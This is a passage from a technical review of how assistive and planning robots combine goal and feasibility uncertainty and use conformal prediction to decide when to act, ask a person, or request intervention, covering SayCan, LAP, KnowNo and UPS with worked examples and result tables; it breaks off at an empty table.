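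Li and colleagues also defined two measures of how well the robot cooperates. *Helpfulness* is α times the cosine of the angle between the robot's motion and the direction of the true target. *Friendliness* is the cosine of the angle between the person's input and the arm's movement. The bell-shaped policy had the highest friendliness throughout the simulation (tied with the positive policy when positions were accurate) and the lowest helpfulness in most combinations. The researchers conclude that more help isn't always better. But both measures depend partly on α itself. A robot that does nothing scores 1 for friendliness and 0 for helpfulness. Since a product of two confidences can't exceed either of them, a policy that multiplies them will tend to score high on friendliness and low on helpfulness. The success rates are better evidence for the bell-shaped policy than either measure.

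Ten people then used a joystick to steer a real arm in 370 trials. The robot aimed at the wrong bolt for 5 or 10 seconds and misplaced the bolts by 1 or 3 centimetres. The bell-shaped policy's success rate was about 6% higher than the negative policy's on average, and its successful trials were significantly quicker. The positive policy's success rate fell as low as 37%, still better than in the simulation. Li and colleagues think people found ways around the false target that the simulated person didn't. In a questionnaire after each trial, participants rated the bell-shaped policy highest and the positive policy lowest.

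The researchers chose the errors themselves, so the study tests how to share control, not whether a robot can estimate its own confidence. It also simulated a manufacturing job without requiring participants to judge depth, the hardest part of remote steering. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the difficulty that makes robotic help desirable.

### Which skill to use next

Someone who says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" may get a sensible reply from a language model that is useless to a robot, such as advice to fetch a vacuum cleaner when the room doesn't contain one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tackled this problem with SayCan, in which the language model can only choose from skills that the robot has already learned. For an instruction i, a state s and a skill with the description ℓ, they calculate

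P(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ P(success | s, ℓ) × P(ℓ | i)

The language model supplies P(ℓ | i), the probability that skill ℓ is a useful next step for instruction i. A learned value function supplies P(success | s, ℓ), the probability that the skill will succeed from state s. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in front of the robot and a low one when the robot is driving through empty space. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two probabilities, adds it to the language model's prompt and scores every skill again, until "done" scores highest.

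The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with probability P(ℓ | i). Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks with a mobile robot in a real kitchen. They report that the value functions nearly doubled performance compared with systems without them.

P(ℓ | i) measures more than uncertainty about what the person wants. If the instruction is "bring me the mug" and the mug is in another room, "pick up the mug" may get a low score because the robot first has to find it, even though the goal is clear. The feasibility term is the skill's value, which could describe a different policy from the one the robot ran. Ahn and colleagues found that policies trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, but they took all their value functions from reinforcement learning.

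Each term influences the choice more when its values are more extreme. If the language model scores two skills at 0.6 and 0.4, the robot chooses the second only if that skill is more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the first. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.01, the second skill has to be more than 99 times as likely to succeed. An overconfident language model can therefore make the value function almost irrelevant, and a value function that scores nearly every skill close to zero can do the same to the language model.

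The product can also lead the robot to replace what the person wants with something easier. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the person wants the glass, but has only a 10% chance of carrying it. The product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the glass and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for the mug, so the robot brings the mug. The person may never learn that the robot chose the mug because it doubted its grip on the glass.

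This happens because pq is the expected value of an action only if the right outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. With those payoffs, an attempt is never worth less than declining. With the payoffs from the earlier drink example, where the wrong drink is worth −0.2 and a drop −1, bringing the mug to this person is worth −0.126. The robot would do better to decline, and better still to tell the person that it will probably drop the glass.

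### When to ask for help

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, use a product to decide when a robot should ask the person a question. Their starting point is KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which asks whenever its calibrated set of plausible options doesn't contain exactly one. In both systems, a language model writes a short list of possible actions and then answers a multiple-choice question about which is best. The probability that it gives to each letter serves as the score p* for that option. Mullen and Manocha multiply this by a feasibility score a:

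p(y) = p*(y) × a(y)

The robot keeps every option y whose product exceeds a threshold. It acts if exactly one option is left, and otherwise asks.

Suppose someone asks for their "coffee cup" and the robot has detected a mug. The language model may copy the person's wording and add a nonexistent object called "coffee cup". It might then give a score of 0.45 to picking up the coffee cup and 0.35 to picking up the mug. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would keep both options and ask an unnecessary question. If the feasibility scores are 0.1 for the coffee cup and 0.9 for the mug, multiplying each option's two scores gives 0.045 and 0.315. Only the mug is above the threshold, so the robot fetches it without asking.

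Mullen and Manocha describe three ways to calculate a. The one that needs the least computation compares the option with the list of objects that the robot has detected. It sets a to 1 if the list contains everything the option mentions and to 0 if it doesn't. A second method allows for mistakes in that list by using a vision model to estimate the probability that each object the option mentions is in the camera image, then averaging the probabilities. Averaging is questionable here. If the mug has a probability of 0.9 and the microwave 0.1, "put the mug in the microwave" scores 0.5, although the robot can't do it without a microwave.

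The third method gives the language model a prompt containing the objects in the scene, the proposed action, and the question of whether that action is possible and safe. The probability of the answer "True" becomes a. This method can reject putting a metal bowl in the microwave, which the other two would allow because both objects are in the scene.

In a simulation with blocks and bowls, the instructions were vague about the object, the number of objects or the position. At a success rate of 60%, KnowNo asked for help in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the new method with the object-list check. Asking the language model whether it was certain produced only one success rate, 77%, and did nearly as well as the new method at that rate. In a real kitchen, the best version multiplied the object-list score by the language model's safety score. At a success rate of 70%, it asked for help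 in 42% of cases, compared with 63% for KnowNo. These comparisons come from trying many thresholds and matching the success rates afterwards, so they don't guarantee that a threshold chosen in advance would do as well.

Neither experiment measured whether the robot could handle the objects. Mullen and Manocha had no suitable mobile robot with an arm, so in the kitchen they used a small wheeled robot and put the objects in its basket by hand. A trial succeeded if the robot chose the right action, came within a metre of the target and turned to face it. Their feasibility score can detect a missing cup or an unsafe plan, but it does not measure how often this robot's grip slips. SayCan's value functions come closer, but they require training for each skill, which Mullen and Manocha wanted to avoid. They also gave the robot a correct list of objects in most tests. In 20 further trials, a vision-language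 model wrote the list. It listed objects that were not there in four of those trials, and the score from the second vision model helped filter them out.

Mullen and Manocha describe the product as the probability that an option is what the user intends, which differs from the probability that the robot will succeed at what the user wants. The revised paper, *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025), presents the method as Bayesian inference. In the abstract, they attribute the improvement to accounting for both the scene and general knowledge about the world, and still report that the method cuts real-world requests for help by over 33% at a 70% success rate.

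The Bayesian reading makes sense when the scene is evidence about the goal. Suppose a person says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one metal and one plastic. The language model scores each bowl at 0.5, and the safety scores are 0.1 for metal and 0.9 for plastic. The products are 0.05 and 0.45, which become 0.1 and 0.9 when rescaled to add up to one. Since people seldom want to put metal in a microwave, the robot can reasonably conclude that this person means the plastic bowl.

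But a robot's poor grip is usually no evidence about what the person wants. If 0.1 and 0.9 were the chances of carrying each bowl without dropping it, the person would still be equally likely to want either. The 0.45 would be the chance of delivering the right bowl, so rescaling it to 0.9 would be a mistake. The exception is when the person knows which bowl the robot can carry and chooses accordingly. A designer therefore has to decide whether to use the feasibility score to revise the robot's guess about the goal or to allow for failure.

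If the room contains only a metal bowl, the request is clear but the product is still low. The robot may keep no options, in which case it asks a question under Mullen and Manocha's rule, but asking which bowl the person means won't help. Their results may also miss such cases, because they define the rate of asking for help as how often the robot keeps more than one option.

### Equal scores with different remedies

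Two situations can have the same confidence score but need opposite responses. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a person wants a heavy jug, but the robot manages to carry it only 30% of the time. In a second case, the person wants one of several similar mugs. The robot can carry any of them 90% of the time, but its best guess has only a 0.3 chance of being the right one. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a score of 0.27 in both cases.

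| | Goal, p | Success, q | Product now | If the person names the object | If another skill or a helper makes the carrying certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy jug | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Similar mugs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The table assumes that every object the person might name is equally hard to carry. Asking a question barely improves the robot's chances with the jug, and a better grip barely improves them with the mugs. Removing all doubt about the goal raises the product from pq to q, and removing all doubt about success raises it to p. A robot that stores only the product, 0.27, can't work out p or q from it.

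The two attempts also differ in expected value. With the same payoffs for a wrong delivery and a drop as before, trying to carry the jug is worth −0.436, because the robot will probably drop it. Fetching the most likely mug is worth 0.044, because the usual mistake is a harmless wrong delivery. If the robot can't ask a question or get help, it should decline to carry the jug but try to fetch the mug. Even the decision whether to act can therefore depend on more than the product.

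Quartey argues that multiplying the two scores isn't justified unless the robot accounts for errors that affect both. Suppose the goal and feasibility scores are both 0.8, and both are wrong only when the camera has mistaken one object for another. The chance that both are right is then 0.8, not 0.64. In general, for scores p and q, the probability that both are right can be anywhere from p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. For scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the range is 0.1 to 0.5, and the product, 0.30, is in the middle.

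Quartey argues that a robot should instead attach each doubt to a particular claim, such as "this is the mug the person means" or "the grip will hold", and identify which decision depends on it. Quartey proposes this for future research and doesn't test it in the dissertation. Quartey suggests judging such a robot by whether its choices improve results and prevent unjustified actions, and by how much time, observation and human help they require.

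### When one score is enough

The strongest case for a single score comes from shared control. If the robot can only take more control or less, it doesn't need to know whether it has doubts about the target or its own accuracy. In both cases, it should let the person do more of the steering. A standard result about averaging two noisy estimates supports this. If the person's errors and the robot's errors are independent and average to zero, the blend with the smallest mean squared error gives the robot a share of

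α = v_person / (v_person + v_robot)

where each v is a mean squared error. The robot's total, v_robot, includes errors from aiming at the wrong object and errors from misplacing the right one. If these contribute 3 and 1 to the total and the person's error is 4, the robot's share is 0.5. Swapping the 3 and the 1 changes nothing.

However, this formula depends on how well the person steers, which the product of the robot's two confidences leaves out. If the person's mean squared error is 16 instead of 4, the robot's share should rise to 0.8. Under Li and colleagues' rule, an unsteady hand reduces the robot's share because it makes the target harder to infer and so lowers the robot's confidence in the person's intent, which means someone with a severe tremor could get less help than someone with a steady hand.

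The argument also fails if the robot has other ways to help. At 16 centimetres, it could move in a direction that suits several targets, as hindsight optimisation does. At 2 centimetres, it could hold the screwdriver at the right angle and leave the final positioning to the person. To choose between these, it has to distinguish uncertainty about the goal from uncertainty about feasibility.

A robot that picks from a fixed list of skills can reasonably rank them by the product if failures and wrong choices do little harm. A designer can also compare this one score with past outcomes and set one threshold. The robot can still keep both terms. SayCan and LAP already calculate them separately, so storing them takes almost no extra effort. When the product is too low, the robot can work on the smaller term first. This raises the product more if each remedy would remove its doubt completely, but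 in practice the remedy may not work, or it may demand too much of the person.

Later systems estimate the two uncertainties separately. *Towards Reliable LLM-Based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin et al., 2025) splits a robot's missing knowledge into how clear the task is and how familiar it is, then produces an overall estimate. In kitchen and tabletop experiments, these estimates matched outcomes more closely than those of existing methods. Familiarity is only a rough guide to feasibility, since a robot may have failed many times at a familiar task. Yuan and colleagues go further by linking each kind of uncertainty to a different response. Their robot asks a question when the task is ambiguous and requests retraining when its policy is incapable of the task.

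## Deciding when to ask with calibrated sets of options

A robot that asks a question whenever its confidence is low needs a threshold for "low". Mullen and Manocha tried many thresholds and compared the results afterwards, which doesn't show a designer which one to use. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold in advance, using labelled past cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85%.

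### Finding the cut-off

The designer collects past requests and labels the right answer to each. These are the *calibration cases*. For each one, a model rates the possible answers, with ratings that add up to one. The score of a case measures how badly the model rated the right answer:

κ = 1 − rating of the right answer

With N cases and an error budget ε, the designer sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. For 80 cases and a 15% budget, 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, so k is 69. If the 69th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that the model rates at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These options form the *prediction set*.

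In the drink example, the ratings are 0.6 for the mug and 0.4 for the glass. Both pass, so the robot asks. If the person then looks at the mug and the ratings change to 0.8 and 0.2, only the mug passes, and the robot can fetch it without asking.

The method relies on a simple fact about ranks. If a new case comes from the same source as the 80 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the 69 smallest is 69/81 = 0.852, and in those cases the right answer is in the set. (Statisticians call the condition *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information.)

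The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold. If it often gives right answers low ratings, the cut-off rating falls, the sets grow and the robot asks more questions. Too few calibration cases have a similar effect. With five cases and a 15% budget, k would be 6, but there are only five scores, so the robot has to keep every option.

### An average over cases

The 85% is an average over all requests and may not hold for each kind. Suppose 80% of requests are clear and 20% are vague, and the set includes the right option for 95% of the clear ones but only 45% of the vague ones. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, so the robot meets its target even though the set leaves out the right option for more than half of the vague requests. Someone whose speech is hard to understand might make mostly vague requests, and the set would then include the right option for them less than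 85% of the time.

The guarantee also averages over the sets of calibration cases the designer could have collected. With 80 cases, about one set in ten gives a cut-off whose true coverage is below 80%. Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robot planning in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They used 400 cases and a stricter budget so that the particular cut-off they calculated would reach its target with 99% probability. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

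### How KnowNo asks for help

KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' system, gets its ratings from the same kind of multiple-choice question as LAP. The language model receives the person's instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes four different next steps. The program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list before the model picks a letter. Rating whole sentences instead would favour short ones, because a sentence usually becomes less probable with each added word.

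If the cut-off doesn't leave exactly one option, the robot shows the person the surviving options and asks them to choose. The person stops the robot if none of them is right. If "an option not listed here" is the right choice, the person supplies the missing step.

KnowNo's main comparison was with Simple Set, which adds options from the highest rating downwards until their ratings reach a target total. In a simulation with vague instructions about blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closest overall to its target success rate of 85%. Its advantage over Simple Set was largest for the vaguest instructions, where it reduced requests for help by as much as 24%.

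Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots. One worked in an office kitchen, where an instruction might be to dispose of something rotten without naming it. The other sorted three pieces of toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. The researchers adjusted Simple Set's target so that both methods would choose the right plan about equally often:

| Robot and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
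|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The paper reports that help fell by 10 to 24% overall. These appear to be percentage points, since it describes the drop from 81% to 67% in the kitchen as 14%. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, which is a lot for someone who finds talking tiring.

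How often the robot asks depends on the model's ratings. The researchers also replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for. The robot still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked in 86% of cases. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports a related problem with a vision-language model that rated many objects at or near zero. A version of KnowNo using those ratings found only slightly more of the relevant objects than a robot that asked questions at random.

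A model can be trained with the cut-off in mind so that it asks fewer questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalised a language model during training when a wrong option passed the cut-off, but only if the right option had passed too, so that the model wouldn't shrink its sets by discarding right answers. On several robot planning problems, this led to smaller sets and fewer requests for help than other ways of fine-tuning the model. Wang and colleagues describe the method as robust on a real robot, with tasks and surroundings that differed from those in training and calibration, but the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

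### Plans with several steps

If the set of options at each step contains the right one 85% of the time, and the steps are independent, then all three sets in a three-step plan contain the right option only about 61% of the time (0.85³). But the steps aren't independent, because what the robot does first changes what it sees next.

Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by treating a whole plan as one calibration case. The plan's rating is the lowest rating that the model gave to any of its right steps, and its score is one minus that rating. If the right steps were rated 0.9, 0.35 and 0.6, the plan's rating is 0.35 and its score is 0.65. The designer then finds the cut-off as before.

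The robot can't see a whole plan in advance, so it tests each step against the same cut-off as the step comes up. The lowest of three ratings is at least 0.3 exactly when all three are, so this is equivalent to testing the whole plan, and the 85% now applies to the plan.

The calibration plans assume that every earlier step was right, so they don't represent the situations a robot enters after a wrong step. This doesn't affect the bound on the failure rate, because a plan with a wrong step already counts as a failure.

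In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) tested four policies that follow spoken-style directions, such as "enter the second door", through scans of real buildings. Calibrating on individual steps usually left coverage below its target. With a 30% error budget, two of the policies often had sets containing only their top-ranked action, and in those cases a robot using them would not have asked for help. Calibrating on the worst step of each route brought coverage of whole routes to within 0.0017 of the target on average when the calibration and test routes came from the same pool. Coverage fell below the target in buildings absent from the calibration data.

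### From the right option to a finished task

A prediction set that contains the right option doesn't bring anyone a drink. The person has to choose that option if the robot asks, and the robot's low-level controller has to carry it out:

P(task completed) = P(right option in set) × P(right option chosen | in set) × P(execution works | right option chosen)

Ren and colleagues set the last two terms to 1 in their proof and list both assumptions among the method's limitations. If the choice is right in 85% of cases and execution works in 80% of those, the robot completes 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of its tasks. If the robot asks in 60% of the cases where the right option is in the set, and the person picks the wrong one 5% of the time, the completion rate falls to 0.85 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95) × 0.80 = 66%.

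The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but completed only 76% of its tasks. Roughly one in eight of its right plans must have failed during execution, compared with about one in forty for the food-sorting arm. Both robots used the same method for deciding when to ask, so nobody could have told from the guarantee that one of them would lose far more tasks than the other.

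Asking more questions is a poor way to close this gap. If execution works 80% of the time, a robot that always learns what the person wants still completes only 80% of its tasks. To complete 75%, it would have to choose correctly in 0.75/0.80 ≈ 94% of cases, so the person would have to answer extra questions to make up for the robot's weak grip. In the drink example, the robot asks, the person says "glass", and the robot drops it half the time, but the calibration counts all of these cases as successes.

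Multiplying each rating by a feasibility score, as LAP does, doesn't remove the problem. Conformal prediction works with any score, including that product, but its guarantee would still cover only whether the right option is in the set.

A designer could instead set a separate limit on execution failures. If the robot chooses wrongly in at most 5% of cases and fails at execution in at most 10%, it completes at least 85% of its tasks, even if the two kinds of failure are related. But the second limit needs evidence from actual attempts. By the earlier calculation, it takes 28 successes in 28 attempts to be 95% sure that a robot's success rate is above 90%, and that applies to only one kind of grasp.

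The assumption about the person is also stricter than it looks. Often several next steps are acceptable, such as bringing either of two sodas. In multi-step plans, the proof then requires the person to choose the acceptable option that the model rated highest. KnowNo lists the options in order of rating and asks the person to pick the first suitable one. If they pick a later suitable option, the proof no longer covers the rest of the plan, even though their choice was acceptable. The researchers assumed in their experiments that people gave faithful help, but users of assistive robots may press the wrong switch or be too tired to read four options.

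### Asking only when the answer changes the action

Two goals can call for the same action. Suppose a robot rates "wants tea" at 0.4, "wants coffee" at 0.35 and "wants water" at 0.25. Tea and coffee both go in the mug, and water goes in the glass. With a cut-off of 0.3, tea and coffee both remain as options, so a robot that counts goals would ask which one the person wants. If it counted actions instead, it would fetch the mug without asking, because both remaining goals call for that action.

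Lidard and colleagues use this idea in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*. Their robot plans an action for each intent that passes the cut-off, adds the ratings of intents that lead to the same action, and asks only if more than one action is left. The robot avoids questions whose answers could not change its action, and it does not need payoffs to calculate the value of information.

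Their method also limits how often the robot asks for help. The designer sets one limit on the rate of missing the right action and another on the rate of asking. The program tries many combinations of a cut-off and a *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's ratings more or less extreme. For each combination, it uses 400 calibration cases to test the hypothesis that the robot would exceed a limit, and it keeps the combination only if it can reject that hypothesis for both limits. With 99% probability, every combination it keeps is within the limits. If it keeps none, the method can't guarantee that this model will meet both limits.

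The limit on help is weaker for tasks with several steps. After a wrong action, the robot may be in situations that the calibration cases don't represent, and it might then ask for help constantly. Limits of 15% on missed actions and 30% on help therefore guarantee only that the robot asks for help in at most 45% of tasks.

In one simulation with five narrow hallways, a robot vehicle had to get past another vehicle and could ask which hallway the other driver had chosen. KnowNo asked in 58% of trials and the new method in 27%, and they produced correct plans at almost the same rate (87% and 86%). When Lidard and colleagues used better models of the other driver, requests for help fell to 4% and then to zero. The reduction was smaller for a real arm that sorted household objects into three bins, where requests fell from 98% of tasks to 87%. This may be partly because each intent there meant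 a different bin, so the robot had nothing to merge.

A robot can still choose the right plan and fail to carry it out. In a test with two arms, both methods chose the right plan 75% of the time. Of a sample of 30 tasks, the new method completed 67% and KnowNo completed 60%, a difference of only two tasks. The researchers point out that a plan in words can be right but too vague for the controller, such as an instruction to put a frying pan in the bin with a pot in it when two bins contain pots. They say their main limitation is the lack of any guarantee about the low-level controller, and they hope to include its failures in later calibration.

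### When new requests differ from the calibration cases

A robot in someone's home will eventually get requests unlike its calibration cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds for a two-armed robot. According to the paper, the conformal guarantee may stop holding if the surroundings change, the operator behaves differently, the hardware wears or the sensors drift.

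In the earlier example, 20% of requests were vague and coverage was 85%. If the robot is used in the home of someone who makes vague requests half the time, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70%, although neither the model nor the cut-off has changed.

The designer could add a safety margin. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes *robust* conformal prediction, which protects coverage for any new source of cases within a chosen distance of the old one. If distance is measured as the largest change in any event's probability, a shift of 0.05 can reduce coverage by at most 0.05, so calibrating for 90% guarantees 85%. But the share of vague requests has risen by 0.30, so the designer would have to calibrate for 115% to guarantee the same 85%. That is impossible, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

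If the designer knows how the requests have changed, reweighting the calibration cases is less wasteful. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x among new requests / probability of x among calibration requests

Of 80 calibration cases, 64 are clear and 16 are vague. Each clear case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each vague case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group has half the total weight. The designer then lowers the cut-off rating until the cases that pass hold about 85% of the weight. The robot will ask more often, but no more than the new mix of requests requires. The estimate is less precise because 80 cases with these weights carry about as much information as 51 equally weighted ones.

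Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested reweighting on a world model's predictions for a real Franka arm. The sets contain possible outcomes of a movement, so the test concerns feasibility more than goals. Mittal and Gupta made large movements more common than they had been in calibration, as might happen when a robot gets a new policy. Under the strongest shift, sets that should have contained the real outcome 90% of the time did so only 55.0% of the time, even though the world model and the physics were unchanged. Reweighting restored coverage to 90.9%. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

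Those conditions were favourable, however, because the shift involved a single measured quantity and the old and new cases came from the same 192 recorded movements. Such weights are much harder to estimate when the inputs are camera images. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this difficulty has held back the practical use of conformal prediction under changing conditions.

*KMM-CP* (2026) explains that reweighting also assumes the right answer to a given request stays the same. If the person starts to say "my cup" for the glass instead of the mug, old cases give the wrong answer however they are weighted. If the change is gradual, the designer can give recent cases more weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes that this preserves coverage only approximately, with an error that depends on the speed of the change and the choice of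 weights.

The robot can also adjust its cut-off while it works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, designed a rule for robots that get feedback only some of the time:

new q = old q + (γ/p)(error − ε)

Here q is the cut-off score, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of getting feedback on this case. The error is 1 if the right answer was outside the set (a miss) and 0 if it was inside. Without feedback, q stays the same. With γ = 0.1, feedback on every case and a 15% error budget, each miss raises q by 0.085 and each success lowers it by 0.015. These changes balance when the robot misses 15% of the time, wherever the cases come from.

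In one test, a real robot arm had learned to wipe with a sponge in a straight line, and the person then switched to a zigzag. The robot's uncertainty rose, and it asked for more corrections and learned the new motion faster than a robot that judged its uncertainty by the disagreement among several policies. Neither a fixed cut-off nor reweighting could have handled this change in the person's wishes.

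The guarantee applies to the long run, though, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work for a limited time. With γ = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, under their formula the error rate can differ from the budget by up to 11 divided by the number of cases with feedback. That is about one percentage point after 1,000 cases, but after 100 the robot could still have missed what the person wanted 26 times.

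## Telling an unclear request from an incapable policy

KnowNo's calibration covers uncertainty about what a person wants, but not about whether the robot arm can do it. Yuan and colleagues designed *uncertainty-aware policy steering* (UPS), in which the robot can answer "none of the above", to cover both.

### From ten motions to a short list

In *policy steering*, a robot draws several motions from a trained policy and carries out the one that best fits the request. UPS draws ten motions from a *diffusion policy*, which turns random numbers into a motion step by step. The policy receives camera images and the arm's position but not the request, so without steering it might put a cup in either of two bins, whatever the person said.

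The policy plans only a short movement at a time, and at that length all ten motions look much alike. UPS therefore uses a world model to predict the images that would follow each movement, and the policy plans its next movement from the last predicted image. Repeating this gives ten imagined attempts at a whole stage of the task, such as grasping or placing.

A VLM writes one sentence about how each attempt ends. The program merges sentences that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above". A second VLM then rates the options against the request. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose policy can put a block in either of the two back holes of a base:

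| Request | Back left | Back right | Block not inserted | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The back left hole | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Carry it out |
| The hole on my dominant-hand side | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Ask "left or right?" |
| The front left hole | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Request an intervention |

This pipeline extends an earlier system, Forewarn, described in *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025). Both systems separate predicting outcomes from judging them. Forewarn fine-tunes a VLM to read the world model's compressed internal state, whereas UPS converts the predictions back into images for an ordinary VLM. Forewarn also takes whichever option the VLM prefers, so it never asks the person what they meant.

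### Guessing the intent before rating the outcomes

Suppose the person asks for the block to go in the hole on their dominant-hand side, and all ten motions put it in the right-hand hole. A VLM that rates the options directly will strongly favour that hole, because it does not account for the possibility that the person is left-handed.

To counter this, UPS queries the VLM in three steps. The VLM lists possible intents θ, estimates how probable each one is given the request L, and rates each option y under each intent. With ℓ for the descriptions of the outcomes, the final rating is

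P(y | ℓ, L) = Σ_θ P(y | ℓ, θ) P(θ | L)

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the VLM gives "right-handed" a probability of 0.6 and "left-handed" 0.4. If the person is right-handed, the right hole gets a rating of 0.95 and "none of the above" gets 0.05. If the person is left-handed, these ratings are reversed. The right hole's final rating is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none of the above" gets 0.41, so the robot has a reason to ask before it moves.

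The VLM writes its ratings as numbers. KnowNo used the probability of each answer letter, but when Yuan and colleagues tried that, the probabilities were often biased towards certain options.

UPS then uses conformal prediction to set a cut-off for the ratings, as KnowNo does. When a request has several acceptable answers, KnowNo scores the calibration case by the highest-rated one, while UPS uses the lowest-rated. For example, if the request is "put the cup in a bin" and the VLM rates the two bins 0.55 and 0.35, KnowNo's score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and UPS's is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Higher scores lower the cut-off, so the options above it tend to include everything the person might have meant, and the robot asks instead of picking for them.

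This makes the robot's questions depend heavily on the mix of calibration cases. A request with two acceptable answers always scores at least 0.5, because the two ratings can't add up to more than one. In the cup and nut experiments described below, half of the 80 calibration requests were ambiguous. Nearly all of these scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and nearly all the others below 0.5, so the cut-off rating must have been between 0.3 and 0.5.

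If only 11 of the 80 requests had been ambiguous and the other 69 had scored below 0.5, the 69th smallest score would also have been below 0.5, and the cut-off rating would have been above 0.5. Two options can't both pass such a cut-off, so the robot would never have asked a question. A designer who expects few ambiguous requests could end up with a robot that always guesses what such requests mean.

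### Act, ask or request an intervention

At each stage of the task, the robot's response depends on which options pass the cut-off:

- If only one option is left and it is a motion, the robot carries it out until the next check.
- If several options are left, a VLM turns them into a question, adds the person's answer to the request and rates the options again. This repeats until one option is left.
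- If only "none of the above" is left, the robot picks one of its motions at random and asks a person to correct it while it moves.

During a correction, the robot records how the person's command differs from what the policy would have done. A small network learns to predict this difference, and another learns when to apply it. The original policy stays the same. For later requests, the robot draws five motions from the original policy and five with the corrections available, so it keeps its old skills. This mix no longer matches the calibration cases, so the researchers have to calibrate the robot again.

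### Results on three tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on two tasks with a real Franka arm and one in simulation. The real arm put a cup in a bin marked "clean" or "dirty" and inserted a block into a left or right hole. The simulated arm placed a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. They planned 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases, with a target of 85%. The cases were to be split evenly between clear requests, which might name the dirty bin, and ambiguous ones, such as "move the cup to a bin".

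Predicting the intent first gave the best balance between including the right options and avoiding unnecessary questions. Prompting the VLM to reason step by step worked badly because it then classified clear requests as ambiguous. Some versions produced a question almost every time.

These are the success rates, each from 20 trials:

| Task and type of request | Base policy | Forewarn | UPS | UPS after retraining |
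|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Nut, clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut, ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |

Five percentage points is a single trial. On clear requests, UPS before retraining and Forewarn were never more than one trial apart, so nearly all of the improvement over the base policy came from steering, which both systems do. On ambiguous requests, UPS succeeded in three more trials than Forewarn with the cup, three more with the block and six more with the nut. (A more detailed breakdown in the paper gives Forewarn no successes at all on ambiguous nut requests, instead of 25%.)

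Success rates understate the difference between Forewarn and UPS. With ambiguous cup requests, Forewarn carried out a wrong action in 8 of 20 trials and UPS in 2. In its other 18 trials, UPS succeeded in 13 and correctly requested an intervention in 5. UPS differs from Forewarn in its intent step, cut-off and ability to ask, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. A robot that can't ask which of two equally likely bins the person means will be right about half the time, however good its ratings are.

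For the cup task, the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, although the robot sampled new motions each time. The cup results are therefore weak evidence about wordings the designers didn't anticipate. The nut task used separate instructions for calibration and testing.

### How much correction the robot needed

The researchers also compared UPS with two versions of *DAgger*, in which a robot runs its policy, receives corrections and adds them to its training data. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they choose. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks a person to take over when several versions of its policy disagree too much. The intervention rate is the average share of an attempt that the person spends correcting the robot, with each question to the person counted as one time step.

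| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
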